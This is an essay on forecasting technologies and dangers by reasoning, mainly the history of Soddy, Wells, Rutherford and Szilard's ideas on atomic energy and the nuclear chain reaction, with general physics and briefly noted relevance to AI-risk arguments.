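# Technologies and Dangers Foreseen by Reasoning: The Nuclear Chain Reaction and Other Cases

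## What it means to foresee a technology by reasoning

People have worked out some technologies and some dangers by reasoning, years before anyone could build or observe them. The usual example is the nuclear chain reaction. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech in a newspaper. As he recalled long afterwards in *England 1933*, he was crossing a street when it occurred to him that the right element could release atomic energy in a self-sustaining reaction. Uranium turned out to be such an element, and in 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

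People who warn of new dangers often cite Szilard's case as a precedent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that artificial intelligence far beyond the human level would kill everyone, retell it in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The case shows at least that an eminent expert can wrongly dismiss an idea. That is only weak support for a warning made today, because experts also dismiss many ideas that deserve it, and hardly anyone retells those stories. Drawing a stronger conclusion requires examining each part of the forecast.

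### Four kinds of claim

A forecaster can make four kinds of claim about a technology, and people tend to confuse them. A possibility claim is that a device or process can exist under the laws of nature. A mechanism claim is that it would work in a particular way, with particular materials or parts. A danger claim is that it would cause serious harm if someone built it or let it continue. A date claim is that it will arrive by a certain time, or not before then.

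Suppose a man keeps sealed bottles of home-brewed ginger beer in a warm kitchen. His neighbour warns him that a bottle can burst, and that the heat will make this happen before the weekend by swelling the liquid, wrecking the kitchen. Three weeks later, gas made by the yeast bursts a bottle and leaves a sticky cupboard. The neighbour was right that a bottle could burst, but wrong about the cause, the damage and the timing. The mistake about the cause matters because a precaution based on it might not work. Leaving a little more room at the top for the liquid to swell would have done almost nothing. A cooler shelf would have helped, but only by luck, since cold also slows yeast.

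Szilard's record is uneven in a similar way. He was right that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and could lead to bombs. But he was wrong about beryllium, his first candidate for the material, and he does not seem to have predicted when any of this would happen.

The four claims also rest on different kinds of evidence. Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about molecular machines, gave the name "exploratory engineering" to the study of what physics permits. The economist Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes him describing its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", which he distinguishes from the time-bound consequences of what people do. A possibility claim is about physical law, so a careful calculation can support it without any knowledge of budgets or politics. A date claim depends almost entirely on what people do, including who pays for the work,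 whether there is a war, and whether anyone chooses to do it. A danger claim needs both kinds of evidence, because the harm depends partly on physics and partly on how people use the device and respond to the warning.

So success with one kind of claim is poor evidence of skill with another. A physicist can show that a machine breaks no law of nature without showing when anyone will build it, and a forecaster who misses the date by thirty years may still have been right that the machine could be built.

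### The missing element

Szilard's idea in 1933 was a conditional. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a biographical page from the US Department of Energy's information office, puts it much as he did himself: if someone could find an element that gave out more than one neutron for each neutron it absorbed, a chain reaction might be possible. He did not know of any such element. A fact or component that the reasoning needs and that nobody has yet found is a missing element. (In Szilard's case it happened to be a chemical element, but the term is wider. It could as well be a material strong enough for some purpose, or a method that nobody has invented.)

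Reasoning of the form "if X exists, then Y is possible" can be sound even if X does not exist. A physicist in 1934 could have accepted every step of Szilard's argument and still expected nothing to come of it, because its conclusion depended on whether an element with the right properties existed, which nobody yet knew. The argument became important as soon as such an element was identified. Had none been found, Szilard would probably be much less well known.

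Some gaps of this kind are much more serious than others. Szilard could describe exactly what property he wanted, and he had a list of 92 known elements in which to look for it. A forecaster who needs "some way" to do a thing, but can't say what would count as finding it, is in a much worse position. Even when the gap is well described, though, a forecaster has very little basis for naming a year, because nobody can schedule a discovery.

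### The physics behind the nuclear cases

All ordinary matter consists of atoms. Each atom has a nucleus made of protons, which carry a positive electric charge, and neutrons, which carry none. Much lighter electrons surround the nucleus and determine the atom's chemistry. According to the Department of Energy, the nucleus fills much less than 0.01% of the atom's volume but typically holds more than 99.9% of its mass. The number of protons determines which element the atom is. Atoms of one element can differ in their number of neutrons, and physicists call these variants isotopes. Some nuclei are unstable and change spontaneously, emitting particles or radiation. This process, radioactivity, has been studied since 1896. It releases energy at its own natural rate, and to make a nucleus change sooner, an experimenter has to hit it with something. The positive nucleus repels protons, but a neutron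 can enter easily because it has no charge. This is why James Chadwick's discovery of the neutron in 1932 mattered so much to Szilard. In fission, a heavy nucleus splits into two large parts and releases energy and more neutrons. Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in 1938, five years after Szilard's idea. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Nuclear Fission*, a uranium fuel pellet the size of an egg holds as much energy as 88 tons of coal.

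### Growth that feeds itself

One fission releases neutrons, and those neutrons can cause more fissions. Whether this leads to a bomb or to nothing much depends on one number, the multiplication factor, k: the average number of new events that each event in a self-feeding process causes. If one event causes k events, and each of those causes k more, the second step has k × k events and the nth step has k multiplied by itself n times:

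N = kⁿ

For a process that starts with N₀ events, the whole thing is multiplied by N₀. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a training text for reactor staff, gives the case of 1,000 neutrons with k = 1.002. After 50 generations there are 1,105. Larger departures from 1 give much more dramatic results. Starting from 1,000 events:

| k | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
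|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 349 | 122 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 2,594 | 6,727 | 117,391 |

At the first step, the top and bottom rows are close (900 events against 1,100). By the fiftieth, the process in the top row has almost died out, and the one in the bottom row is more than 20,000 times larger. A small difference between individual events is enough to produce this gap. On average, each event in the bottom row causes only 0.2 more events than each event in the top row.

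When k is below 1, even the total number of events over all time is finite. The sum 1 + k + k² + k³ + … equals 1/(1 − k), so with k = 0.9 each starting event leads to ten events in total, including itself. The amplification can still be large. In the Department of Energy's *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication*, a steady source of 1,000 neutrons a second produces a neutron level of 2,500 when k is 0.6 and about 71,400 when k is 0.986. The total grows without limit as k approaches 1, and the sum is infinite when k is 1 or more.

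A process that feeds itself does not necessarily explode. The reactor text gives the example of 1,000 neutrons going through one generation in a reactor that is running steadily. Fast neutrons cause a few extra fissions, which brings the number to 1,040. Then 140 leak out of the core, nuclei capture another 180 before they have slowed down, 100 more leak out, and materials other than fuel absorb 125. That leaves 495 for the fuel to absorb. Each of these yields about 2.02 new neutrons on average, so the next generation begins with 1,000 and k is exactly 1. With Szilard's two neutrons for one, the next generation would begin with 990, k would be 0.99 and the reaction would die out.

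A smaller fraction of the neutrons leaks out through the surface of a larger lump of fuel, so k rises with size. The critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) in which k reaches 1.

When k is large enough for a process to grow, the length of each step determines whether anyone can intervene. The average lifetime of a neutron in a reactor can be as short as one ten-millionth of a second, according to a training page from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. At that rate, fifty steps take five millionths of a second. Bacteria that divide every twenty minutes take nearly seventeen hours to complete fifty steps, which gives people time to notice the growth.

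The formula holds only while k is the same at every step, and in practice something always lowers it. A bomb blows its own fuel apart, and the yeast in the ginger beer runs out of sugar. Anyone who claims that a self-feeding process is dangerous therefore needs to give a reason to think k is above 1 and explain how big the process gets before k falls. The same requirement applies to epidemics and to replicators, which are machines or organisms that copy themselves. It is harder to apply to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, because it is much less obvious what counts as one event.

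### Questions to put to a forecast

*Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) scores about twenty historical cases of people acting early against a threat. Rick Korzekwa wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, and rated each case on seven criteria: how many years ahead people acted, how novel the threat was, how far other scientists shared the concern, how complex a prediction the solution needed, how specific the solution was to the threat, how much feedback was available along the way, and how severe the threat was. Szilard scored highest, at 7.24 out of 10. The criteria are useful, but the ranking is not worth much, because Korzekwa spent only about half an hour on each case and called the ratings highly subjective, and for more than half of the cases the upper end of his estimate was above Szilard's score.

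None of the seven criteria covers whether the forecast came true. *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book predicting mass famine, scored 5.99, although Korzekwa counts Ehrlich's predictions as inaccurate. The 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for gene splicing, scored slightly lower, at 5.70. Leaving out accuracy makes sense for a survey meant to find efforts that resemble work on AI risk, but it means that a high score is not evidence that the forecaster reasoned well. Judging the reasoning requires asking different questions about each case.

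- What did people already know? This means the laws and measurements available at the time, including any that later turned out to be wrong.
- What did the forecaster infer from it? Papers, patents and letters from before the outcome are much better evidence here than memoirs. Szilard told the story of his idea twice, and the BBC's *A Point of View* notes that the details differ slightly.
- What was missing, and could the forecaster say where to look for it?
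- Who objected, and why? An objector may be attacking the mechanism or the date while everyone remembers him as having denied the possibility. He may also have judged the evidence of his day correctly and still have been wrong about the outcome.
- What happened? For a danger claim this is often the hardest question. A false alarm is a danger claim that turned out to be wrong. It can look just like a danger that people averted because somebody warned them, since in both cases the harm never comes, and a danger that is still open looks the same for as long as it stays open.
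- How far out was the date? Some forecasters never gave one. This protects them from being early or late, but it also leaves anyone who believes them with no idea how soon to act.

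## Frederick Soddy and H. G. Wells on atomic energy and atomic war, 1901 to 1914

By 1903, thirty years before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, two scientists in Montreal had worked out that atoms hold far more energy than any fuel. Early in 1914 H. G. Wells published a novel in which "atomic bombs" destroy the centres of Paris and Berlin. Neither the scientists nor Wells knew how to release the energy.

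### From the heat of radium to the energy in all atoms

The two scientists were Rutherford, then a professor at McGill University, and Frederick Soddy, a young English chemist. According to the encyclopedia entry *Soddy, Frederick*, they developed their theory of radioactivity between 1901 and 1903. The historian Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, sets it out. The atoms of a radioactive element turn into atoms of another element, and in any short interval the same fraction of the remaining atoms changes. If there are N₀ atoms at the start, the number left after a time t is

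N = N₀e^(−t/T)

where T is the mean life of an atom of that element. The atoms do not age. A radium atom that has lasted ten thousand years is no more likely to change tomorrow than one that formed this morning.

The rate at which radium gives out heat could already be measured, and the theory made it possible to estimate the total it would give out before it was used up. A reviewer of Soddy's work in The Spectator (1909) wrote that radium produces as much heat in about three and a half days as the same weight of coal does in burning, and then continues to produce it. If coal gives 8,000 calories per gram, radium gives about 95 calories per gram per hour, which can be rounded to 100. (A calorie is the heat that warms one gram of water by one degree Celsius.)

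The heat falls off as the atoms run out, but the total is easy to find. It equals the starting rate multiplied by the mean life, just as if the radium kept up its first rate for one mean life and then stopped. With a mean life of about 2,300 years, the sum is

100 × 24 × 365 × 2,300 ≈ 2,000,000,000 calories per gram

or about 250,000 times as much as coal.

Early estimates varied widely. In 1903 Rutherford and Soddy gave a lower limit of 15,000 calories per gram per year, about a sixtieth of the rate used here. The Spectator's reviewer put radium's total energy at two million times that of coal, but releasing that much would take about 19,000 years at the rate given in the same review. These differences affect the conclusion little, because even at the 1903 lower limit, radium would release more than four thousand times as much energy over 2,300 years as the same weight of coal.

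Scientists could not tell from the heat alone where the energy came from. According to Kragh, Marie and Pierre Curie and other French specialists would not commit themselves to the view that it came from changes inside the atom. Rutherford and Soddy accepted this view, and also thought that all atoms held energy of this kind, including those that showed no radioactivity.

Soddy (1909), in *The Interpretation of Radium and the Structure of the Atom*, explained why. The book grew out of six popular lectures he gave in Glasgow in 1908, and he revised it several times, most thoroughly in 1920. His first step was close to a deduction. Uranium slowly turns into radium, so it must contain the energy of the radium it will become, plus whatever it gives out on the way. He estimated that uranium held about 13% more energy than the same weight of radium. Chemists had known uranium for a century without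 noticing anything remarkable about it, because it changes so slowly.

Soddy extended his claim about radium to lead, gold and other elements by analogy. Radium is chemically so similar to barium and calcium that he saw no reason why it alone should have such a store of energy, though he said only that the others had it "in all probability". He was partly right. Every nucleus heavier than that of ordinary hydrogen has energy of this kind as part of its structure, but not every element can be used as a fuel. Nuclei of about the size of iron's are the most tightly bound, and splitting them absorbs energy.

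### What Soddy knew and what he lacked

Soddy showed his audience a bottle holding about a pound of uranium oxide, worth about £1, and told them that it contained the energy of at least 160 tons of coal. A ton of uranium could light London for a year. But the energy was practically worthless because it would take a thousand million years to come out.

Speeding it up would mean changing one element into another at will, as the alchemists had hoped to do to make gold. Soddy pointed out that making an ounce of gold from silver would probably use up the energy of hundreds of tons of coal, while breaking down a heavier element into gold would release so much energy that the gold would hardly matter. He compared his own generation to people who had seen wildfires but could not yet light a fire.

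He thought it could "scarcely be doubted" that scientists would one day manage it, but he thought that day was far off and named no year. He wrote of the method, "At present we have no hint of how even to begin the quest."

Soddy was in a much worse position than Szilard would be in 1933. He thought he needed a way to change the rate of decay, but he had nowhere in particular to look for one. He was right that atomic energy could be harnessed but wrong about the mechanism. Nobody has found a useful way to speed up the natural decay of uranium. Reactors and bombs rely instead on fission triggered by neutrons, which were still unknown when Soddy wrote.

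Soddy wrote much less about danger. Near the start of the book he imagines telling an architect that his bricks could serve as an explosive far stronger than dynamite, but he uses the example to convey how surprising radium was. Later he wonders whether the story of the Fall of Man preserves the memory of a lost civilisation that had learned to transmute matter and then, "for some unknown reason", fell back into savagery. He does not suggest that a weapon was the reason. He had been blunter in a 1904 lecture to the Corps of Royal Engineers, where he said that whoever gained control of this store of energy would have a weapon that could destroy the earth. This was a very early warning of the danger, though he did not know how either the weapon or the power station would work.

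### Wells's bombs

Wells (1914) dedicated *The World Set Free* to Soddy's book and acknowledged that he owed "long passages" of the novel to its eleventh chapter. In the novel, a professor in Edinburgh holds up a bottle of fourteen ounces of uranium, worth about a pound, and tells his audience that it has the energy of 160 tons of coal. He then discusses primitive man and fire, and ends with a vision of watered deserts, thawed poles and a new Eden, all of which are in Soddy's book. The professor also says that if the energy came out in one instant it would blow everyone present to fragments, a statement with no counterpart in the 1920 version of Soddy's chapter.

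A chemist called Holsten solves the problem in 1933, when he makes a speck of bismuth disintegrate and injures his hand and chest. Twenty years of practical difficulties follow. In 1953 the first atomic engines go into power stations, and cars and aircraft soon have them too. The engines are so cheap to run that they ruin the coal and oil industries and throw millions out of work. Gold, one of the waste products, loses its value. In 1956 war breaks out between the Central European powers and an alliance that includes France and Britain. An air raid on Paris destroys the Allied headquarters, and two French airmen set off to bomb Berlin in return.

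Their weapons are black spheres two feet across, made of Carolinum, a fictional element. The bomb-thrower lifts one to the side of the aeroplane, bites through a celluloid stud to let in air, and heaves it overboard. The air activates a substance Wells calls the "inducive", which starts the outer layer of Carolinum decaying, and the decay releases more inducive. This is the closest the novel comes to a chain reaction, but it works more like a fire eating into a log. There is nothing like a critical mass, and Wells's scientists have tested Carolinum in tiny quantities.

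The bomb is a "continuing explosive" that melts into the ground and becomes a small volcano, which may erupt for weeks, months or years. Carolinum gives out half its energy in seventeen days, half of the remainder in the next seventeen, and so on. At that rate a fully active bomb releases less than a millionth of its energy in any one second, whereas a fission bomb releases nearly all of its energy within about a millionth of a second.

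| In the novel | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A chemist breaks up atoms of a heavy element in 1933 | Rutherford changed one element into another in 1919; the discovery of fission followed in 1938 | Right that it would happen; the year fits neither event |
| The material is bismuth and the product is gold | The material was uranium and the products were lighter elements | Wrong |
| Atomic power stations from 1953 | The first to supply a public grid opened in 1954 | Right, and very close on the date |
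| Atomic cars and aircraft drive out the old kinds within about three years | They never went into use | Wrong |
| Atomic bombs fall on cities in a world war in 1956 | The United States bombed two Japanese cities in 1945 | Right about the weapon and its use, eleven years late |
| Both sides have the bombs | Only the United States had them | Wrong |
| Each bomb goes on exploding for weeks or longer | Each was over almost at once | Wrong |
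| Airmen drop the bombs by hand | Aircraft dropped them, from mechanical racks | Right about aircraft |
| The ground stays radioactive afterwards | Nuclear explosions do leave radioactive material behind | Right |
| The rulers set up a world government | They did not | Wrong |

Wells cared most about the political remedy. In the novel, nations submit to a world government rather than risk further use of the bomb, according to *H. G. Wells. The World Set Free*, the University of Illinois Library's note on his manuscript. In a preface of 1921, Wells called this "a sort of epidemic of sanity" among rulers. He held that science had made separate sovereign states impossible, and that trying to keep them would bring one disaster after another. Looking at the League of Nations, he admitted that no such epidemic had occurred.

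### Forecast or story?

Wells did not claim much for the details. In the same preface he called the novel one of three "fantasias of possibility" and said that "the misses in the story far outnumber the hits". He had set the war as late as 1956 partly to keep it believable, partly to hedge, and partly to give his chemist time to finish the work. He added that atomic energy itself might come in 1956 "or for that matter 2056". Since he allowed for a difference of a century, he should not get credit for predicting the dates 1933 or 1953.

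The novel contains one real argument about danger. Wells observes that the energy people could command had grown throughout the nineteenth century and was still growing. In war this meant a growing power to destroy, while the ability to escape had not grown at all. So sooner or later a weapon small enough to carry in a handbag would wreck half a city, and governments that went on fighting in the old way would use such weapons on each other. This argument depends only on Soddy's figure for the energy in the atom and the assumption that somebody will find a way to release it, not on Carolinum.

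So I would call the book a conditional forecast with a great deal of invented detail around it.

Rutherford and Soddy deserve nearly all the credit for the claim that atomic energy could be released, since Wells took the physics from them, including Soddy's example of the bottle of uranium oxide. Soddy also warned of the danger before Wells did, though only in outline. Wells added an account of what would follow if rival states acquired the energy before changing how they dealt with one another. A careful reader in 1914 could have learned a good deal from Soddy and Wells together, but not where to look for a method of releasing the energy or when to start worrying about it.

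### What Szilard took from the novel

Szilard read *The World Set Free* in Berlin in 1932 and discussed it decades later in dictated recollections that are not very reliable on the details. In the shorter of his two accounts, he says the book came out in 1933, which would make it no older than his own idea. In the longer one, he correctly says that Wells wrote it in 1913, but he also credits Wells with naming the year artificial radioactivity was discovered, although Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced that discovery in early 1934.

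In both accounts Szilard denies that the novel gave him the idea of a chain reaction. He says he had taken it for fiction, and that Rutherford's "moonshine" remark was what started him wondering whether such things could happen. Still, he brings the book up while explaining why he did not leave physics for biology in 1933, so he evidently thought it had some effect on him. He also recalls a conversation in 1932 with Otto Mandl, who had acquired the rights to publish Wells in German. Mandl thought mankind could save itself from endless wars only by taking on some heroic enterprise, such as leaving the earth. Szilard replied that if he came to agree, he would probably go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could make such a journey possible.

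Wells's influence on Szilard is clearest in what Szilard did once he had the idea of a chain reaction. In 1934 he applied for a patent on it, which he assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He explained that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. Like the rest of his account, this explanation comes from memory, but it fits what he did at the time. On the evening after his discovery, Wells's Holsten also thinks that he ought not to publish, then reflects that if he burned his papers, someone else would be doing the same work within twenty years.

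## Szilard's chain reaction and Rutherford's "moonshine", 1933 to 1938

People who retell Szilard's story usually treat Rutherford's speech in Leicester, which set Szilard thinking, as a blunder. Whether it was one depends on what Rutherford said, and the surviving reports differ.

### What Rutherford said at Leicester

Rutherford spoke at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. According to The Times the next day, he said that a single proton hitting an atom might release much more energy than it brought in, but that on average nobody could expect a gain. He called the process a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking moonshine. Nature's summary of 16 September left out the reasoning and called such hopes "the merest moonshine". Backreaction's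 *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reprints both the Times passage and Nature's summary.

The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) gave readers in New Zealand, Rutherford's home country, a single cabled sentence saying that experiments had proved hopes of using atomic energy to be moonshine. American papers worded it more carefully. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the New York Times version, in which it was moonshine to say that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

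That version makes Rutherford look very good, since nobody in 1933 had the means. But A. S. Eve's 1939 biography gives another passage from the same speech, in which Rutherford says atomic energy has no commercial value and thinks scientists are "not likely ever" to control it well enough to give it any. The two passages don't conflict, so he may well have said both. If so, he was right about the methods of 1933, but his hedged guess about the future turned out to be wrong.

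### The arithmetic of proton beams

The methods he had in mind came from his own laboratory, the Cavendish in Cambridge. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built a machine there that fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei in two. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV). An electronvolt is the energy a proton gains when it is accelerated through one volt. A proton with 0.5 MeV could therefore release 34 times the energy it carried. One newspaper looked forward to "the complete abolition of irksome manual labour".

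The trouble was that almost every proton missed. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the rate of direct hits at about one in a million. For a million protons of 0.5 MeV each, the sum is

energy in: 1,000,000 × 0.5 = 500,000 MeV

energy out: 1 × 17 = 17 MeV

return: 17 / 500,000 ≈ 0.00003

To break even, one proton in 34 would have had to hit, about 30,000 times the rate the machine could achieve. In a lecture in January 1936, Rutherford put the rate at one hit per hundred million protons, which makes the return another hundred times smaller.

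Ernest Lawrence, who had invented a rival accelerator at Berkeley, told the press in 1933 that this was "purely a matter of marksmanship", but nobody can aim at a single nucleus. A charged particle also loses energy to the electrons of every atom it passes, so most protons stop before they meet a nucleus. Most of the eminent physicists who commented sided with Rutherford. Einstein compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal seemed.

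Rutherford's argument against proton beams was sound and rested on measurements. It did not cover the uncharged neutron, which Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory about a year and a half before the speech.

### Whether Rutherford was hiding something

According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argued in a 2011 paper that Rutherford realized neutrons might release nuclear energy, feared how it would be used in a war, and followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect.

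There is some evidence for the fear. In a public lecture in 1916, Rutherford said he hoped nobody would learn to release the atom's energy before mankind had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he took aside Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and told him that experiments on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey took this as a serious hunch, but Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether it was one or idle talk.

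There is much less evidence for a policy of disguise. In 1922 Rutherford told an old friend in a private letter that he slept soundly, because if atoms could be made to disintegrate on a large scale, it "should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". This argument is weak, since it shows only that nature had not put the right materials together in the right way. He also wrote the letter ten years before the neutron was discovered, so it can't establish what he thought in 1933. His lecture of January 1936 is harder to reconcile with Jenkin's view. He told his audience that slow neutrons were extraordinarily good at transforming nuclei and that this "opens up new possibilities", if only someone could produce them in quantity without using much energy. He is unlikely to have drawn public attention to slow neutrons if he was trying to conceal the prospect. The simpler explanation is that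 Rutherford disliked newspaper speculation, had a good argument against the schemes of the day, and did not see how to get the neutrons.

### Szilard's reasoning

That last difficulty was the one Szilard's idea removed, though he did not begin with neutrons. According to Badash and colleagues, he first went to see Rutherford with a scheme in two stages. Alpha particles (helium nuclei) would hit light elements and knock out protons, and the protons would hit lithium and produce two alpha particles each. On paper this gives two alpha particles for every one that goes in. But if each stage works about once in a million tries, then the multiplication factor k is at most

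2 × (1/1,000,000) × (1/1,000,000)

or two in a million million, and the reaction dies at once. Szilard later told his friend Edward Teller that he had been "thrown out of Rutherford's office".

The calculation is different for neutrons, because nuclei do not repel them and they lose almost no energy to the electrons they pass. A neutron keeps going until it hits a nucleus or leaves the material, so in a large enough block most neutrons will hit a nucleus.

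They still have to come from somewhere, and making them in an accelerator would bring back the old arithmetic. Szilard's answer was that the reaction should make its own. Suppose an element gives out two neutrons whenever a neutron reacts with it, and suppose a fraction f of all neutrons react in this way, while the rest escape or end up in nuclei that absorb them and give nothing back. Then

k = 2f

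and the reaction grows if f is more than one half. A larger block loses a smaller share of its neutrons, so if the element absorbs few of them uselessly, there is some size beyond which f passes one half. Past that point the energy needed to start the reaction hardly matters, since a single stray neutron will do.

This is a good argument, and none of its steps needs a discovery later than 1932 except the supposition about the element.

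Nobody knows exactly when Szilard thought of the chain reaction. *Three questions about the sustained nuclear chain reaction* (Anderson, 1973) quotes Szilard's memoirs, in which he has the idea at a traffic light on the day he reads about Rutherford's speech, irritated as always by experts who declare that things cannot be done. In another account he could place the meeting only in August, September or October. Popular histories give the date as 12 September, when newspapers reported the speech. But Badash and colleagues write that the speech led him to take his charged-particle scheme to Rutherford, and suggest that the cold reception there may have turned him towards neutrons. If so, he had the idea some time after reading about the speech. The earliest firm evidence in these accounts is a patent application of March 1934, and it matters little whether he had the idea three or six months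 before that.

### Eighty-one doublings

Wells's Carolinum burned for weeks, and the reason a real chain reaction can explode is the speed of repeated doubling. Take a kilogram of uranium-235, the kind of uranium in the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. It contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei. Suppose one neutron splits one nucleus and both of the neutrons that come out go on to split others, so that k is 2. After n steps the number of nuclei split is

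1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

Since 2⁸¹ is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, some 81 doublings are enough to reach practically every nucleus in the kilogram. After 71 doublings, less than a thousandth of the uranium has split, and the final doubling accounts for half of the total. In a bomb each doubling takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 81 take less than a millionth of a second. Each nucleus releases about 200 MeV when it splits, so the kilogram releases as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT.

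If k were exactly 1, a chain started by a single neutron would not branch. It would split the nuclei one after another, and at the same pace the kilogram would last about 800 million years. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that getting from one nucleus to a useful quantity means scaling up by more than twenty powers of ten, which a chain reaction with k above 1 can do.

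The calculation is idealised. Some neutrons always get lost, so k is less than 2, and the uranium blows itself apart before all of it has split. A bare kilogram is too small to sustain the reaction, so the calculation applies to a kilogram's worth of nuclei inside a larger lump. Szilard couldn't have done this calculation for uranium in 1933, because nobody knew then that uranium nuclei split.

### What the patent describes

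Szilard's application of March 1934 covered several inventions. In June he moved the chain reaction into a separate application, which became British patent 630,726. He completed the text in April 1935, and the Patent Office accepted it in 1936, but it was not published until 1949 because he had asked for secrecy. The patent is much more confused than the story of the traffic light, but it is much better evidence of his thinking.

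It begins well, with a chain reaction carried by particles that have no positive charge. But Szilard did not commit himself to ordinary neutrons. He thought there were heavier ones too, with about twice or four times the mass, and his main example needs a double neutron:

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron

carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron

(The numbers count the protons and neutrons in each nucleus.) The ordinary neutron that comes out of the carbon goes back to the beryllium and restarts the cycle. By modern figures, the beryllium step absorbs 1.67 MeV and the carbon step releases about 5, for a net gain of about 3.3 MeV, roughly a sixtieth of what a fission releases. Nobody has found a double neutron that holds together well enough to do this. Even if one existed, each cycle would use one neutron and produce only one, so k could never exceed 1, and any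 losses would bring it below 1.

Szilard also gave a reaction that branches:

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + neutron + neutron

This is the two-for-one exchange he wanted, but each reaction absorbs 1.67 MeV, which the incoming neutron must supply. A neutron that arrives with 4 MeV leaves two neutrons with about 2.3 MeV between them. If they share it evenly, neither has enough to repeat the reaction, so the chain stops.

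Szilard had a respectable reason for this mistake. According to the masses in print in 1934, a beryllium nucleus weighed more than the pieces it would break into, so breaking it should have released energy. He supposed that the nucleus stayed whole only because nothing had disturbed it, and that a neutron might be enough to break it. But beryllium is stable, and the physicist Hans Bethe later showed that the published mass of helium was wrong.

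In a passage of the March application that does not appear in the published patent, Szilard describes chains of ordinary neutrons alone. He says that they need a "metastable" element, meaning one whose mass is high enough for it to fall apart and release energy, and he correctly names uranium as an example, along with thorium. His evidence was that both elements give off alpha particles. This shows that their nuclei can lose energy by shedding a small piece, but it does not show that a neutron will break them or that more neutrons will come out when it does.

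### Whether anyone should have listened

The historian Alex Wellerstein, who has studied the patent in detail, concludes that it describes neither a bomb nor a working reactor. Szilard had no evidence that any element behaved as he needed, so he assumed the existence of particles nobody had seen. Wellerstein thinks it would have been completely reasonable for a reader in 1934 or 1935 to dismiss the scheme as too speculative. He thinks Szilard's real achievement came in 1939, when Szilard understood fission sooner than most because he had already spent years on the rest of the problem. Weart, another historian of the period, likewise calls Szilard "uniquely qualified" by then.

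A reader who had studied Szilard for years objected in the comments under Wellerstein's analysis. The reader argued that a good inventor drafts a patent as broadly as he can, so Szilard's apparent confusion may have been caution, and that the error about beryllium came from the people who had measured the masses. The reader also argued that the patent's flaws cannot explain why Szilard's colleagues dismissed him, because they had not read it. They dismissed him because they didn't believe that nature allowed a chain reaction. And the patent does describe a weapon, the reader added, because Szilard wrote that if the thickness of the material exceeded the critical value, "I can produce an explosion". Wellerstein replied that this used hindsight to pick the correct pieces out of a mass of wrong ones. He regards the mention of uranium as a coincidence.

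Wellerstein is right that nothing specified in the published patent would have worked, and a physicist who put no money into it in 1935 made no mistake. He seems a little hard on the uranium passage, though. Szilard was looking for nuclei heavy enough to release energy by breaking up, and uranium is one. That condition is necessary for a chain reaction, though very far from sufficient. Wellerstein is also right that Szilard had no reaction that would produce an explosion, but Szilard's worry about military uses was not a post-1945 invention.

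Neither side disputes the general argument, which did not depend on any example in the patent. The sensible response was to test some elements, and the tests would have been cheap.

### The search for an element

Szilard wanted to test all 92 known elements, but the work seemed so boring to him that he planned to hire somebody to do it. He estimated the cost at £2,000. Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and the leader of the Zionist movement, tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia.

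So in the summer of 1934 Szilard borrowed radium that St Bartholomew's Hospital in London was making little use of. He and T. A. Chalmers, a young physicist there, exposed beryllium to the radium's gamma rays and found that it gave off neutrons. The discovery was useful but did not bring a chain reaction closer, because the energy that freed the neutrons came from the gamma rays. They also found a way to separate the newly radioactive atoms of an element from the ordinary ones, which physicists still call the Szilard–Chalmers effect. Within about a year of taking up the subject, Szilard had a reputation in nuclear physics, though it did not get him a place at the Cavendish.

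Szilard kept trying to interest Rutherford. In a letter of May 1936, he warned that if chain reactions proved possible and became widely known in the next few years, it was "very unlikely" that anyone could prevent their misuse. Rutherford died in 1937, and there is no sign that Szilard had persuaded him.

After beryllium failed, Szilard turned to indium, which failed too. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the secret patent, that a chain reaction in indium was out of the question, and asked for the patent to be withdrawn. That same month, chemists in Berlin found the first clear sign that uranium nuclei split. Five weeks later Szilard cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

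Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at uranium in 1934 and split its nuclei without knowing it. The group detected new radioactive substances and mistook some of them for elements heavier than uranium. That year the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might instead be breaking into large pieces. According to Ord, she offered no proof, and her paper had little influence.

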